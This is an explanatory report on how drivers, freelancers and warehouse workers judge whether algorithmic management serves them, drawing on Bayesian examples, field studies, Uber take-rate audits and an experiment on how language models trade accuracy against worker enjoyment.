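Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows why a long record of correct payments may leave a worker no wiser about alignment. To compare two explanations, A and B, she multiplies her old odds by a ratio:

new odds of A against B = old odds × (chance of the evidence if A is true ÷ chance of the evidence if B is true)

The numbers in this example are invented. Carla drives for a platform that may be fair, keeping a modest share of what passengers pay, or extractive, keeping as much as it can. She considers the two equally likely. The platform's payment software may be accurate, paying the quoted amount 99% of the time, or error-prone, paying it 90% of the time. She considers these equally likely too, and she has no reason to think that extractive platforms are more likely than fair ones to have error-prone software.

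Carla then receives 50 correct payments. Each one multiplies the odds that the software is accurate by 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1, so all 50 multiply those odds by about 117 (1.1⁵⁰). But a fair platform and an extractive one with accurate software both pay correctly 99% of the time, so the payments leave the odds that the platform is extractive unchanged (0.99 ÷ 0.99 = 1).

A passenger shows Carla his receipt, which reveals that the platform kept half of the fare. Suppose a fair platform keeps that much on 10% of trips and an extractive one on 50%. Such a receipt is five times as likely if the platform is extractive, so even odds that it is extractive become five to one.

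| Evidence so far | Odds that the software is accurate | Odds that the platform is extractive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 50 correct payments | 117 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 50 correct payments and one receipt | 117 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Odds of 5 to 1 mean a probability of 83%, so Carla could still be wrong. A second receipt that showed a smaller share would lower the odds to about 2.8 to 1, because 90% of trips on a fair platform produce such receipts, compared with 50% on an extractive one.

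How Carla came to see the receipt also matters. If passengers show drivers their receipts only when the platform has kept an unusually large share, every receipt she sees will look bad, whichever kind of platform she works for. She could then learn something from how often passengers show her receipts, but not from what any one receipt shows.

The example assumes that both kinds of platform pay what they quote equally often. If they don't, workers can learn something about a platform's alignment from its payments. A company that often underpays and rarely overpays gives its workers good reason to doubt both its intentions and its calculations.

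### Drivers and the surge map

Lee and colleagues interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers in 13 US cities, most of them part-time, and 12 passengers. They also read 128 posts from drivers' online forums and 132 from the companies. Uber and Lyft had told drivers that requests went to the closest driver, but the software also used other factors, such as ratings and time spent online.

That partial explanation made some drivers trust the software too little. One driver received a request more than ten minutes away and could see three other drivers next to the passenger. He concluded that the system had probably mixed up its location data, and he turned the trip down. The request may have been a mistake, or it may have followed a rule nobody had told him about. Another driver once drove 17 miles to pick up a passenger because few others were working and he believed he was the closest.

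Drivers who knew more about how the system assigned trips could avoid unwanted ones without refusing them. One knew that Lyft searched a wider area for passengers the longer a driver waited, so he switched the app off and on at traffic lights. Other Lyft drivers blamed distant requests on errors or thought that higher-rated drivers got priority. Some of them refused the trips, which lowered their acceptance rates.

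Rosenblat and Stark studied Uber drivers for nine months, collecting about 1,350 items from five forums and interviewing seven drivers. They warn that people who post on such forums may have stronger opinions or more problems than other drivers. Much of the discussion was about surge pricing, and drivers could test what the app showed by driving to the places it highlighted.

Drivers who followed surge prices were often disappointed. The price depended on where the passenger was, so a driver in an area paying 3.5 times the normal fare could receive a request from a neighboring area at 1.5 times. Sometimes so many drivers arrived that the surge disappeared. Uber also described live measurements of demand and forecasts in much the same language. When a driver complained that a night Uber had promoted as the biggest of the year had been very slow, a support worker replied that forecasts based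 on past years could never be completely accurate.

Experienced drivers began advising newcomers not to chase the surge. In Lee and colleagues' interviews, more than half of the drivers said surge information didn't influence them. This looks like reasonable distrust of one function of the app, based on repeated tests.

Drivers had less evidence of whether Uber served their interests, but they had some. In one e-mail, Uber's support staff warned a driver that he could lose his account if passengers kept complaining that he cancelled trips to wait for surge pricing. Rosenblat and Stark say it is unclear whether Uber designed surge pricing as much for drivers' earnings as for passengers' convenience, but they think Uber's opposition to such cancellations suggests that passengers came first. Penalties can reveal more than payments about a company's priorities because they show what it will stop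 workers from doing for their own benefit.

Drivers could also learn from published prices. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare in September 2015 was $5. Uber took a $1 fee and then at least 20% of the remaining $4, which left the driver with $3.20 at most. Uber therefore kept at least $1.80, or 36% of the fare, though a driver who knew only the commission rate might have thought it kept 20%.

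Some drivers collected their own evidence with trip logs and dashboard cameras. Uber cut one Texas driver's pay for a trip roughly in half after the passenger accused him of taking an inefficient route. He sent Uber a video of the passenger directing him turn by turn, and Uber restored his pay. A driver without a camera might have had no way to prove that the passenger chose the route.

### Freelancers with a secret score

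Unlike drivers, who could at least test a surge map, the freelancers studied in *The Invisible Cage* (Rahman, 2021) couldn't test the rule that mattered most to them. An online labour platform rated them with an algorithm whose criteria it kept secret. Rahman spent more than three years interviewing people on the platform, examining archives and observing the platform as a registered user.

Under the platform's old system, almost every freelancer had close to five stars, partly because the system was easy to manipulate, so clients could not use the ratings to tell good workers from bad. Rahman gives this as the reason for the secrecy in a summary for the Marxist Sociology Blog, *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021). After the platform changed the system, some freelancers' scores rose when a project ended, others fell although nothing seemed to have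 gone wrong, and others stayed the same. Even the most successful freelancers couldn't work out why. Those who thought they had found the rule had trouble confirming it, because the algorithm had changed or seemed to work differently for someone else.

Experience did not teach these freelancers whether the system was reliable. A freelancer can see that she received $8 when she expected $9, but she can't recognise a wrong score if she doesn't know how the platform calculates it. Even if the new scores were more accurate than the old ones, they may have given her no reason to trust them.

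Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others limited what they did on the platform. Their responses depended on how well they were doing, how much they needed the work and whether their scores had fallen. Rahman's dissertation, *Invisible cages* (2019), calls behaviour in these conditions "superstitious reactivity", because people could never verify whether their actions affected their success. For example, a freelancer whose score happened to rise after she sent a client a thank-you note might keep sending notes for years. A freelancer who took fewer projects after a bad score would have fewer chances to find out that the drop was a fluke.

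The platform offered no appeal. Freelancers who depended on it and had lost points sometimes asked clients to hire them outside the platform, although they could lose their accounts for doing so.

### Workarounds as signs of distrust

Such workarounds are better evidence about trust than ordinary compliance, because people take risks to use them. In *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, Cameron and Rahman compared workers at a ride-hailing company and a freelance platform, which they call RideHail and FindWork. They used 107 interviews with 63 drivers, 59 interviews with freelancers, 18 interviews with customers, and messages from 200 freelance projects. Both researchers also worked on the platforms.

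Workers on both platforms thought customers' ratings were arbitrary, so they tried to control them before a job began. Drivers phoned passengers before picking them up and cancelled on those who seemed rude, accepting a worse cancellation rate to avoid a bad rating. One freelancer refused to start a project until the client promised five stars and a good review. Another offered a very low price in return for a perfect rating.

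Workers who use these tactics distrust the information that goes into the algorithm but trust what the algorithm does with it. A freelancer who gives up income to get five stars doubts that clients will rate her fairly, yet she must believe that the platform will count those stars and show them to future clients.

Workarounds can also make the system worse at the job workers don't trust it to do. If enough freelancers bargain for perfect ratings, the ratings no longer distinguish good work from bad. The platform may respond by hiding its criteria, which would prevent honest freelancers from learning from them.

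### Warehouse workers, managers and "tricks"

Warehouse employees can ask a human manager what the numbers mean. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports a two-year study of Amazon warehouses in the United States. One of the researchers observed three online communities of workers, collected the 2,500 most-discussed posts from each and interviewed 16 workers, each from a different warehouse. Amazon measures workers by their "rate", the number of tasks they complete per hour. According to forum posts, new pickers had to retrieve more than 200 items an hour, and the figure could reach 420 in busy seasons.

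Amazon did not always explain the tracking to new staff. One worker assumed that a computer recorded everything she did. When she moved to a job delivering empty containers, she asked why managers had stopped scanning her badge. They told her that they entered this work into the computer by hand, so the system recorded less on its own than she had assumed.

Managers also decide what to do when the records are wrong. If a worker goes more than a few minutes without scanning an item, the system may log "time off task", and she has to explain the gap. A broken conveyor belt can look the same as an unauthorised break. One worker found that the system had recorded an hour of her work as a break, but her managers believed her because she got on well with them. Another said that managers sometimes accepted his explanations and sometimes gave him a warning for delays that weren't his fault.

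A worker whose manager always corrects the tracking system's errors may come to trust the system, even though she has mainly learned about her manager. She could discover this as early as her first day under a new manager who doesn't correct the errors.

Cheon and Erickson found that workers learned about the system mainly from online communities, rather than from managers or colleagues. The pace of work and the distance between workstations left little chance to talk, and some workers searched online to avoid asking a manager.

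Workers also learned the system's rules by getting around them. The system measures the time between scans, so a worker with ten copies of a book can scan one copy and the shelf ten times, then put all ten on the shelf together. A picker with a portable printer can print barcodes for items and shelves and scan them where she stands. If her assigned route is too spread out, she can log out for five minutes so that the system gives it to someone else, then log back in for a better one.

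The tricks suggest that these workers understood the measurements well, although the researchers could not inspect Amazon's software to confirm it. The tricks also suggest that the workers had little faith in the purpose of the measurements. Workers complained that the same target applied to easy and awkward items, and that break time counted against their rate.

### Theories that workers share

Online communities let workers compare far more evidence than they could gather alone. They are most useful when a worker can try a suggestion and quickly see the result. Lee and colleagues describe a driver who asked how to improve a rating of 4.63 after 38 rides. She received about 50 comments in two hours, including advice to give many short rides downtown during the day. Drivers who asked such questions often reported later that the advice had worked.

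Some of the advice may have worked, but ratings also tend to recover after an unlucky start. Suppose passengers give this driver 4.8 stars on average. After another 100 rides at that level, her overall rating would be (38 × 4.63 + 100 × 4.8) ÷ 138 = 4.75, even if she changed nothing. She might still credit the advice and pass it on. The experienced drivers who told her that her rating would settle over time gave her a better explanation.

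Forums were less useful for understanding how the apps assigned trips and set surge prices. When a driver complained that he had received a request from across the city although other drivers were closer, people sympathised but could not explain it. Sympathy may make the job more bearable, but it doesn't make drivers' beliefs about the app more accurate. Drivers also joked about surge areas that extended into a lake.

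A shared theory can also be wrong. Drivers often thought that passengers rated them as harshly as they would rate a film or a restaurant. Most of the 12 passengers Lee and colleagues interviewed said they rated drivers more leniently than products. The sample is small and people may overstate their own generosity, but drivers had little chance to hear passengers' views.

Repetition makes such errors more convincing. In Carla's case, two receipts from separate trips, each showing a large share for the platform, would raise the odds that it was extractive to 5 × 5 = 25 to one. If she saw the same receipt posted twice on a forum, the odds should stay at five to one. A reader who misses the duplication will become too distrustful, and a much-shared screenshot of a huge bonus can make people too trusting in the same way.

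Official ratings can also be influenced by earlier ratings. For *Recursive Impacts of Algorithmic Management on Trust and Employee Productivity* (2025), Korogodsky interviewed 35 former employees of a financial firm he calls FinPro. Staff rated one another constantly, and software combined the ratings into a profile that colleagues read before meetings. One former employee worried that people sometimes gave feedback to match the profile instead of forming their own view. If so, ten similar ratings might have given an employee much less evidence about her work than ten independent ones. The firm also required six of every 18 weekly ratings to be negative, so she couldn't tell whether a colleague had criticised her because of her work or to meet the quota.

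### Small choices and consent

People can keep working willingly under a system without learning whether it serves them. Cameron (2024) argues in *The Making of the Good Bad Job* that algorithmic management produces this willingness by giving workers constant but narrow choices. *Remanufacturing Consent*, an earlier abstract of her research, describes a five-year qualitative study of ride-hailing. Cameron told the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* that a driver may complete only a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times.

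At many of these moments, the driver can either follow the app's suggestions and hope that it pays off, or decline several rides in a row to try to push up the price. Cameron considers these choices small but real. She argues that both approaches give drivers a sense of control and keep them online, which is one of the company's main aims.

The idea goes back to the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in an American factory in the 1970s. Cheon and Erickson recount how he and his colleagues made a game of beating their production quotas. He became absorbed in winning even though he knew his effort mostly benefited the company. Cheon and Erickson see something similar in the warehouse tricks, many of which help people reach the rate managers want.

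A driver who switches her app off and on and then gets a better trip has learned something about how the app assigns trips, but nothing about how much of the fare the company keeps. Getting the better trip may still make the whole arrangement feel fairer to her. Cameron's research describes how drivers experience their work but does not compare their beliefs about pay with records, so it does not establish how often this happens.

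What drivers learn probably depends on the game they play. Cameron distinguishes two kinds, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Some drivers concentrate on pleasing passengers and check their ratings constantly. They get on well with the app, which regularly shows them that passengers are satisfied. Others try to finish trips quickly at the highest pay. They find that the app doesn't let them track their efforts accurately, so they often build their own tools and come to see the app as an opponent. These drivers collect the evidence they would need to notice a fall in pay.

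Workers can take part willingly without being deceived. Cameron says that most people she talked to enjoyed app-based work or thought it better than their alternatives, and they may well have been right. *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026) disputes how far Burawoy's theory applies, arguing that AI at work brings closer surveillance and opaque decisions instead of the kind of consent he described. The disagreement may partly reflect differences between jobs, since drivers choose when to log in and where to wait, while pickers have fixed shifts and targets on their screens.

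### When the system changes

When companies change their systems, rules that workers have learned can stop working. Rahman's freelancers faced this problem when they tried to understand their scores. Cheon and Erickson admit that Amazon could block the warehouse workers' tricks they describe, though they suspect that the workers didn't tell them about every trick.

Long experience can even slow a worker's reaction to a change. Suppose Carla's platform installs new payment software after her first 50 trips, and the new software is careless. Of her next 30 payments, 27 are correct and three are wrong. Each correct payment still multiplies the odds that the software is accurate by 1.1, while each wrong one multiplies them by 0.01 ÷ 0.10 = 0.1. If Carla assumes that the software never changes, she calculates:

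117 × 1.1²⁷ × 0.1³ ≈ 1.5

She still thinks the software is slightly more likely to be accurate than careless. A new driver who starts with even odds and sees only the latest 30 payments would put the odds that it is careless at about 76 to one. The new driver is right because she has no outdated evidence to outweigh those payments.

Carla could solve this by giving older payments less weight, but she would then overreact more easily to one bad week. An announcement that the software had changed would help her more, because she would know which payments to disregard.

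Neither driver would notice if the platform started keeping a larger share but still paid exactly what it quoted, so their trust in its alignment would have a sensitivity of zero. A driver in Raleigh, North Carolina, told Rosenblat and Stark that he read new terms on his phone and discovered that Uber had raised its commission on its service for larger vehicles from 20% to 28%. He could object because Uber stated its share as a percentage. A platform that shows drivers only a dollar amount for each trip can charge passengers more and keep the difference without changing any number the driver sees.

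## How workers' beliefs compare with pay records

Uber drivers can rarely see what their passengers pay, but the company records both the fare and the driver's pay for each trip. Two research teams, one in the United States and one in Britain, obtained those records with drivers' help. The American team also asked drivers how much of the fare they thought Uber kept, so it could compare their answers with the records.

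### Believed, actual and fair shares

*FairFare* (Calacci, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a web tool of the same name that the researchers built with a drivers' union in Colorado. The union wanted to know Uber's take rate. The researchers first planned to put a code in each car that passengers could scan to report what they had paid. Drivers thought this was too risky, because Uber might close their accounts if passengers complained.

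Drivers connected their Uber accounts to FairFare through Argyle, a company that retrieves payroll data. To check the data, one researcher drove for Uber while another booked the rides, and the figures matched what both saw in the app. The team left out Lyft because Argyle's Lyft data did not include the passenger's price.

The union recruited 45 drivers through its email list, a WhatsApp group and visits to the local airport. Their accounts contained 76,625 usable rides from 2017 to 2024. For each ride, the researchers calculated:

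take rate = Uber's fees ÷ (passenger's price − tip)

Drivers answered a short survey before they saw their own results. On average, they estimated that Uber kept 55% of their fares, and they thought 21% would be fair. Uber actually kept 33%. The table applies these shares to a $20 fare, ignoring tips, taxes and other charges.

| | Uber's share | Uber keeps | The driver gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drivers believed | 55% | $11.00 | $9.00 |
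| What the records showed | 33% | $6.60 | $13.40 |
| What drivers thought fair | 21% | $4.20 | $15.80 |

Drivers believed Uber kept 55%, but it kept 33%. They overestimated its share by 22 percentage points, so they trusted Uber too little. They were right that Uber kept more than the 21% they considered fair, but the excess was 12 points rather than the 34 they believed.

An error of that size could cost a driver money. Suppose a rival app offers the same fares and openly keeps 40%. A driver who thinks Uber keeps 55% would expect to gain $3 on a $20 fare by switching, but she would lose $1.40.

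No record can show whether 21% is the right share. The figure is close to the 20% commission that Uber charged in Savannah in 2015, so drivers may have been comparing Uber's current share with what it used to take.

### How large the error was

The 22-point error could be larger or smaller depending on which years drivers had in mind when they answered 55%. In the Colorado data, Uber's take rate peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022, then fell to about 24% in 2024. If drivers were thinking of 2024 fares, they overestimated the take rate by 31 points, and it was only 3 points above the rate they thought fair. If they were thinking of the peak, they overestimated it by 11 points, and it was 23 points above the rate they thought fair.

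Drivers who remembered the peak may have been slow to notice the drop. Calacci and colleagues could not test this because each driver could take the survey only once. Surveying the same drivers in 2022 and 2024 would have shown how much their beliefs changed with the 20-point drop, and so how sensitive their trust was.

Other uncertainties are smaller. Uber's average take rate across all rides was 30%, slightly less than the 33% in the survey comparison, perhaps because the 33% figure gives each driver equal weight. The researchers excluded rides on which Uber lost money, for example because it had given the passenger a discount. Including them would lower Uber's actual share and make the drivers' error larger.

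If drivers also counted taxes and other charges as part of what Uber took, that would explain little of the gap. Excluding tips, passengers paid $21.89 on the average ride and drivers received $13.60 in base pay, so everything else came to 38% of the price.

### Why drivers may have guessed too high

Much of what drivers knew about fares came from passengers. Union members told the researchers about angry passengers who got into the car complaining of an exorbitant price. Some drivers calmed them down by showing them how much the driver was getting. Passengers with ordinary fares have less reason to mention them, so these conversations probably led drivers to overestimate Uber's usual share.

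Surge pricing may make this worse. Uber's most common take rate was about 39% on surge rides and 27% on others. But the average for surge rides was 31%, barely higher than the average for all rides.

Extreme cases also make better stories than averages. Uber kept 80% or more of the fare on some rides, and the union's organisers found such examples useful when negotiating over a state law on pay transparency. A driver who hears mainly about those rides could easily guess that Uber keeps 55%.

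Recruiting through a union probably affected the answers, but it is hard to tell in which direction. Union members may hear more complaints about pay and think worse of Uber than other drivers do. But organisers said some drivers were too wary to sign up, and these may have included the most suspicious ones. The study had only 45 participants, all from one area, so it can't be used to estimate what American drivers believe on average.

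Calacci and colleagues acknowledge that they sympathise with workers. One was a part-time organiser for the union and another drove part-time for Uber. Those sympathies are unlikely to explain the overestimate, because it was awkward for the union. Organisers responded by looking for data that better fitted their members' stories.

### 1.5 million trips in Britain

The British team had data on many more trips but did not survey drivers' beliefs. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) relied on people's right under data-protection law to demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, which supported the drivers' court cases in Amsterdam, made the requests for 258 Uber drivers. The replies covered more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024.

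Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files for each driver. The files had no trip number linking each fare to the driver's payment, so the researchers matched the two by time. They removed names and other identifying details before analysing the data.

Uber used to keep a fixed commission of 20%, and later 25%. In early 2023, it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, which varies the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Both depend on the time, the location, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber has not disclosed.

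Until February 2022, the commission in the records always matched the rate Uber had advertised, so drivers who trusted that rate were right. For the next year, the records no longer showed what passengers paid, and the researchers could not calculate Uber's share of fares again until dynamic pricing began.

After the change, Uber's mean take rate was still 25%, but the median driver's rate rose from 25% to 29%. Only 46% of drivers kept an average of at least 75% of the fare. Uber took more than half of the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

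### How a stable average can hide a larger cut

Uber can keep a larger share of passengers' money without changing its mean take rate if it takes a higher percentage of expensive fares and a lower percentage of cheap ones. The three trips in this table are invented, but their mean and median match the audit's.

| Passenger pays | Uber's share | Uber keeps | Uber would keep at a fixed 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
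| £10 | 6% | £0.60 | £2.50 |
| £20 | 29% | £5.80 | £5.00 |
| £40 | 40% | £16.00 | £10.00 |
| **Total: £70** | **Mean 25%, median 29%** | **£22.40** | **£17.50** |

Uber keeps £22.40 of the £70, or 32%, so the driver gets £4.90 less than she would have under a fixed 25% commission. The mean of the three percentages is (6 + 29 + 40) ÷ 3 = 25%, which is lower than 32% because it gives the £10 trip the same weight as the £40 one.

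Binns and colleagues found this pattern in the records. Uber tended to keep a larger share of the fare on trips where passengers paid more per minute. "So the more the customer pays, the less the driver actually earns per minute," Binns said in the University of Oxford's *Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off*.

Dynamic pricing makes Uber's interests less aligned with the driver's. Under a fixed 25% commission, raising a passenger's price from £16 to £24 also raises the driver's pay from £12 to £18. Under dynamic pricing, Uber can raise the price and leave the driver's pay at £12.

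The researchers also estimated how much Uber kept, before its other costs, for each hour a driver spent on trips. This amount rose 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. They attribute the increase to Uber's larger cut of expensive fares, but other causes probably contributed. They report that the commission was 20% until 2021, so the earlier period includes a year at a lower rate. They don't mention adjusting for inflation.

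Uber rejected the audit. A spokesperson said the company did "not recognise the figures", according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, and Uber called some of the claims "totally false". It said the percentage it kept had been stable for several years when averaged across the week, but could vary between weeks and between drivers. It added that drivers see what they will earn before accepting a trip and receive a weekly summary of how fares were split.

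Uber's claim of a stable average is consistent with the audit's mean of 25%. It doesn't rule out the finding about expensive fares, since a weekly average can hide the pattern in the table. Uber began showing drivers the weekly average around the end of 2024. It calculates the figure differently from the researchers, subtracting passengers' discounts and payments to third parties from its own share. A driver who trusts the weekly figure may be right about the average by Uber's method but not know how much Uber keeps from her highest-fare trips.

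### Hourly pay and waiting time

How much hourly pay fell depends on which hours count as work. Uber counts the time a driver spends heading to a passenger or carrying one. A British employment tribunal also counted time spent logged in and waiting for a request, and the Supreme Court upheld its view in 2021. The table compares average pay in the years before and after dynamic pricing began, adjusted for inflation but not for costs such as fuel and insurance.

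| Hours counted | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

A driver who looked only at her earnings for time spent on trips would see little change and miss most of the loss, which came from the hours between trips. Waiting time had increased since 2022, and in most months from 2023 onwards, drivers spent longer waiting for their next trip than carrying passengers.

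These averages include people who joined after the change, so Binns and colleagues also followed 114 drivers who worked before and after it. Hourly pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21. They found no clear difference between the two groups in experience or hours worked. What happened to a colleague's pay was therefore an unreliable guide to a driver's own, and a few drivers who assumed the new system had lowered their pay would have been wrong.

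The audit cannot show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing at the same time, and drivers may have changed how they worked. The researchers also warn that their 258 volunteers are a tiny share of Uber's roughly 100,000 drivers in Britain, and that people who sign up with a campaign group may have had more problems with the company. The volunteers were similar in age and gender to drivers in general. The finding that take rates now vary is firmer, because a fixed commission cannot produce such variation.

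### Whether pay became unpredictable

Drivers learn over the years what different trips tend to pay. To find out whether dynamic pricing had made that knowledge useless, Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another. The models used more than 60 details of each trip, such as distance, duration and time of day. The researchers scored them on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse.

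| Trained on trips from | Predicting pay in | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.84 |
| 2022 | 2023 | −54.02 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.89 |
| 2019 | 2024 | 0.83 |

The prediction for 2023 failed completely, and the researchers conclude that drivers' old knowledge may no longer have helped them. But the 2023 data predicted 2024 well, so they add that drivers might gradually learn the new pattern.

The evidence that old knowledge became useless is weaker than it looks. Several of the researchers' scores contradict their report that data from before 2022 consistently predicted 2023 and 2024 poorly. For example, a model trained on 2019 trips predicted 2024 almost as well as one trained on 2023 trips. A score as bad as −54 could also mean that Uber had changed how it recorded something, as it did with fares in February 2022.

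Good predictions for single trips would not make a driver's income stable, however. She might know what a trip to the airport usually pays but not how long she will wait for one.

### What drivers suspected

Before the audit, the researchers held a workshop with 15 drivers who belonged to Worker Info Exchange. Dynamic pricing had started a few months earlier, and the drivers already had theories about it. Their comments helped the researchers decide what to measure, so some of their suspicions can be checked against the pay records.

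| What some drivers suspected | What the records showed |
|---|---|
| Uber keeps more than 25% | True of the average for 54% of drivers, but not of the mean across the sample |
| Drivers wait longer between trips | True |
| Refusing trips leads to fewer or worse offers | Unclear: drivers whose pay held up had accepted slightly more trips |

One driver said he had received £32 of the £64 a passenger paid. The audit found that such trips happen and that Uber tends to take more from expensive ones, but it did not find that a 50% cut was typical. If he assumed that Uber kept half of every fare, he made the same kind of mistake as the drivers in Colorado.

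The suspicion that Uber penalises drivers for refusing trips is the hardest to check, because drivers who accept more trips might earn more either because Uber favours them or because they wait less. SF Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System* reports that an Uber spokesperson in the United States denied that the company punishes drivers for turning down trips, and dismissed a critical survey of drivers as unrepresentative. But according to Binns and colleagues, Uber's chief executive told investors in early 2024 that the company was working on targeting trips to drivers according to their preferences and behaviour. That statement gives some support to drivers who think their past choices affect their offers, but it doesn't show that refusing a trip brings a penalty.

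The workshop can show that some of the drivers' suspicions were right, but not how accurate their beliefs were overall. Nobody asked the 15 drivers to estimate the take rate or their waiting time, and the paper quotes only some of their comments.

### Later American audits

American studies since then have reported much higher take rates than those in the Colorado data. A Columbia University paper followed 24,532 trips by a single driver. Uber's share was about 32% when it began setting a separate price and payment for each trip, and rose to at least 42% by the end of 2024, according to Slashdot's *Researchers Accuse Uber of Using Opaque Algorithm To Dramatically Boost Its Profits*. Over part of the same period, the share in the Colorado data fell towards 24%.

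The two studies covered drivers in different places and also defined the take rate differently. The Columbia paper counts everything the driver doesn't receive, while FairFare counts the fees Uber charges the driver. Suppose a passenger pays $30, of which $18 goes to the driver, $8 to Uber in fees and $4 to taxes and tolls. The take rate is 40% by the first definition and 27% by the second. Anyone who asks drivers to guess the take rate needs to tell them which definition to use.

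Len Sherman of Columbia Business School later analysed nine years of records from three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, who had completed about 50,000 trips. Each had driven in the same city for at least five years. Their take-home pay stayed flat while fares rose, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation*. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* reports that Uber kept more than half of the fare on some rides, compared with 15–20% about a decade earlier.

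Three drivers are too few to represent a country, regardless of how many trips they made. Uber disputed Sherman's estimates and reported an average take rate of 21% for the third quarter of 2025, according to Feedbagel's *Uber's take rate exceeds 50% in some cities, driver study finds*. The Colorado drivers had also called a 21% share fair, although the two figures may not count the same charges.

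A larger analysis from Seattle, *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025), used drivers' tax records for more than 1.4 million trips. Uber took an average of $4.69 from each fare in 2019, and that amount had risen steeply by 2024. Uber had blamed Seattle's high prices on rules that guarantee drivers a minimum income, but the report argues that Uber's growing share also contributed. The report comes from a drivers' union, and both the union and Uber have an interest in the explanations they offer.

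### Dynamic pay in interviews and in court

*The human price of dynamic pay* (2026), published by the Trades Union Congress, a federation of British unions, includes 11 workers' accounts of being paid this way. Mehmet, who had driven for Uber in London for almost nine years, described a trip for which the passenger paid £25 and he received £12.50. He seldom asks passengers what they paid because the question makes them uncomfortable. He suspects that Uber limits how much he can earn, because his income stays about the same when his hours change.

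Sharp's report also quotes Vladimir, another London driver, who used to calculate his pay exactly in a spreadsheet from the mileage and time. He now keeps screenshots of fares and tracks his costs. When he disputes a payment, he says, Uber replies that the payment matches the time and distance, and closes the case. A courier in the Midlands believes that the apps he works for learn the lowest pay he will accept, and will keep offering £3 orders to someone who keeps taking them.

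These accounts show what drivers believe and how they try to check it, but the report doesn't compare them with the drivers' records. Mehmet's steady income might reflect a limit in the software, or he might work the busiest hours first and drop only quiet ones when he cuts back. His trip and waiting records could help distinguish these explanations.

The TUC also presents the Oxford findings more starkly than the researchers did. It says Uber takes over half of the fare on "many trips", while the researchers wrote "some", and it leaves out Uber's mean share, which stayed at 25%. A driver who knew the audit only from this summary could greatly overestimate Uber's typical share.

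In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange International filed a collective action against Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. The OECD's *Uber Drivers Sue Over Harmful Algorithmic Pay System* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, puts the number of drivers at more than 240,000. The organisation argues that Uber's systems for setting pay and allocating work break European data-protection law.

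It commissioned the consultancy Oxera to estimate what drivers had lost. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that Oxera estimated an average loss of £5,300 a year since 2021 for affected drivers in Britain and €7,500 a year since 2022 for those in the Netherlands. Real hourly pay had fallen by £3.44 in Britain and €7.15 in the Netherlands. These are one side's estimates in a dispute that the court has yet to decide.

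The British estimate is close to the fall of £3.14 an hour in the Oxford audit, but the two may not be independent. Worker Info Exchange supplied the audit's data, and its international arm commissioned Oxera. Both groups also supplied material for the TUC's report. If the three sources cover many of the same drivers, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate samples would be.

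The campaign may influence what drivers believe. In *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a page inviting drivers to join the claim, Worker Info Exchange International says that Uber takes more than half of the fare "in some cases". The audits support that statement, but a driver who remembers only "more than half" would overestimate Uber's usual share.

### Trust in other decisions

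The Colorado survey covered only Uber's share of the fare. Drivers who overestimate that share may still have accurate beliefs about their hourly earnings, which they can calculate themselves. They may also trust Uber too much on other matters, such as how carefully it checks accusations of fraud.

In a few experiments, workers' beliefs can be compared with the facts on matters other than pay. Workers in the hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues overestimated the share of men among the algorithm's hires. The call-centre recruits studied by Tong and colleagues rightly trusted the AI's feedback more than their managers'. The recruits could test that feedback on their next calls, but a driver who suspects that Uber kept half of a fare cannot check this in the same way.

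## What language models weigh when they manage people

Uber's software sends a driver an offer or a warning, and she can't ask it to explain either one. A manager built on a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can talk with a worker. It can ask why she was late, explain why a colleague got the shift she wanted, and write that it hopes her mother recovers soon.

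A platform chooses what its algorithm maximises, even if it keeps that choice secret. An employer that uses a language model gives it instructions in ordinary language, and tendencies from the developer's training fill the gaps in those instructions. For example, an employer may tell a model to assign work efficiently without saying how much a worker's boredom should count. The model's decisions will still imply some weight for boredom, even if that weight is zero, and the employer may not know the weight any better than the worker does.

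Researchers can estimate such weights by giving a model the same kind of decision many times and changing the details.

### Accuracy against enjoyment

In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people in the United States to play a manager who assigns special projects to either an employee or an AI system. For each project, participants saw the employee's expected accuracy minus the AI's (−35 to 35 points) and how much more or less the employee would enjoy the project than her usual work (−100 to 100). Each person made 63 decisions. The researchers also gave 21 language models nearly the same instructions and had each model decide on all 315 projects 40 times.

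The instructions said that the accuracy figure already included any effect of enjoyment on effort. A manager who cared only about results would therefore have ignored enjoyment, but people and most of the models took it into account. This formula describes people's choices:

chance of choosing the employee = σ(offset + 0.09 × accuracy difference + 0.03 × enjoyment)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The offset represents a general preference for employees or AI. Dividing the weight on accuracy by the weight on enjoyment gives an exchange rate, the number of enjoyment points needed to make up for one lost point of accuracy. The rounded weights above give 3, and the researchers' more precise estimate is 3.46 (95% confidence interval 3.11 to 3.87).

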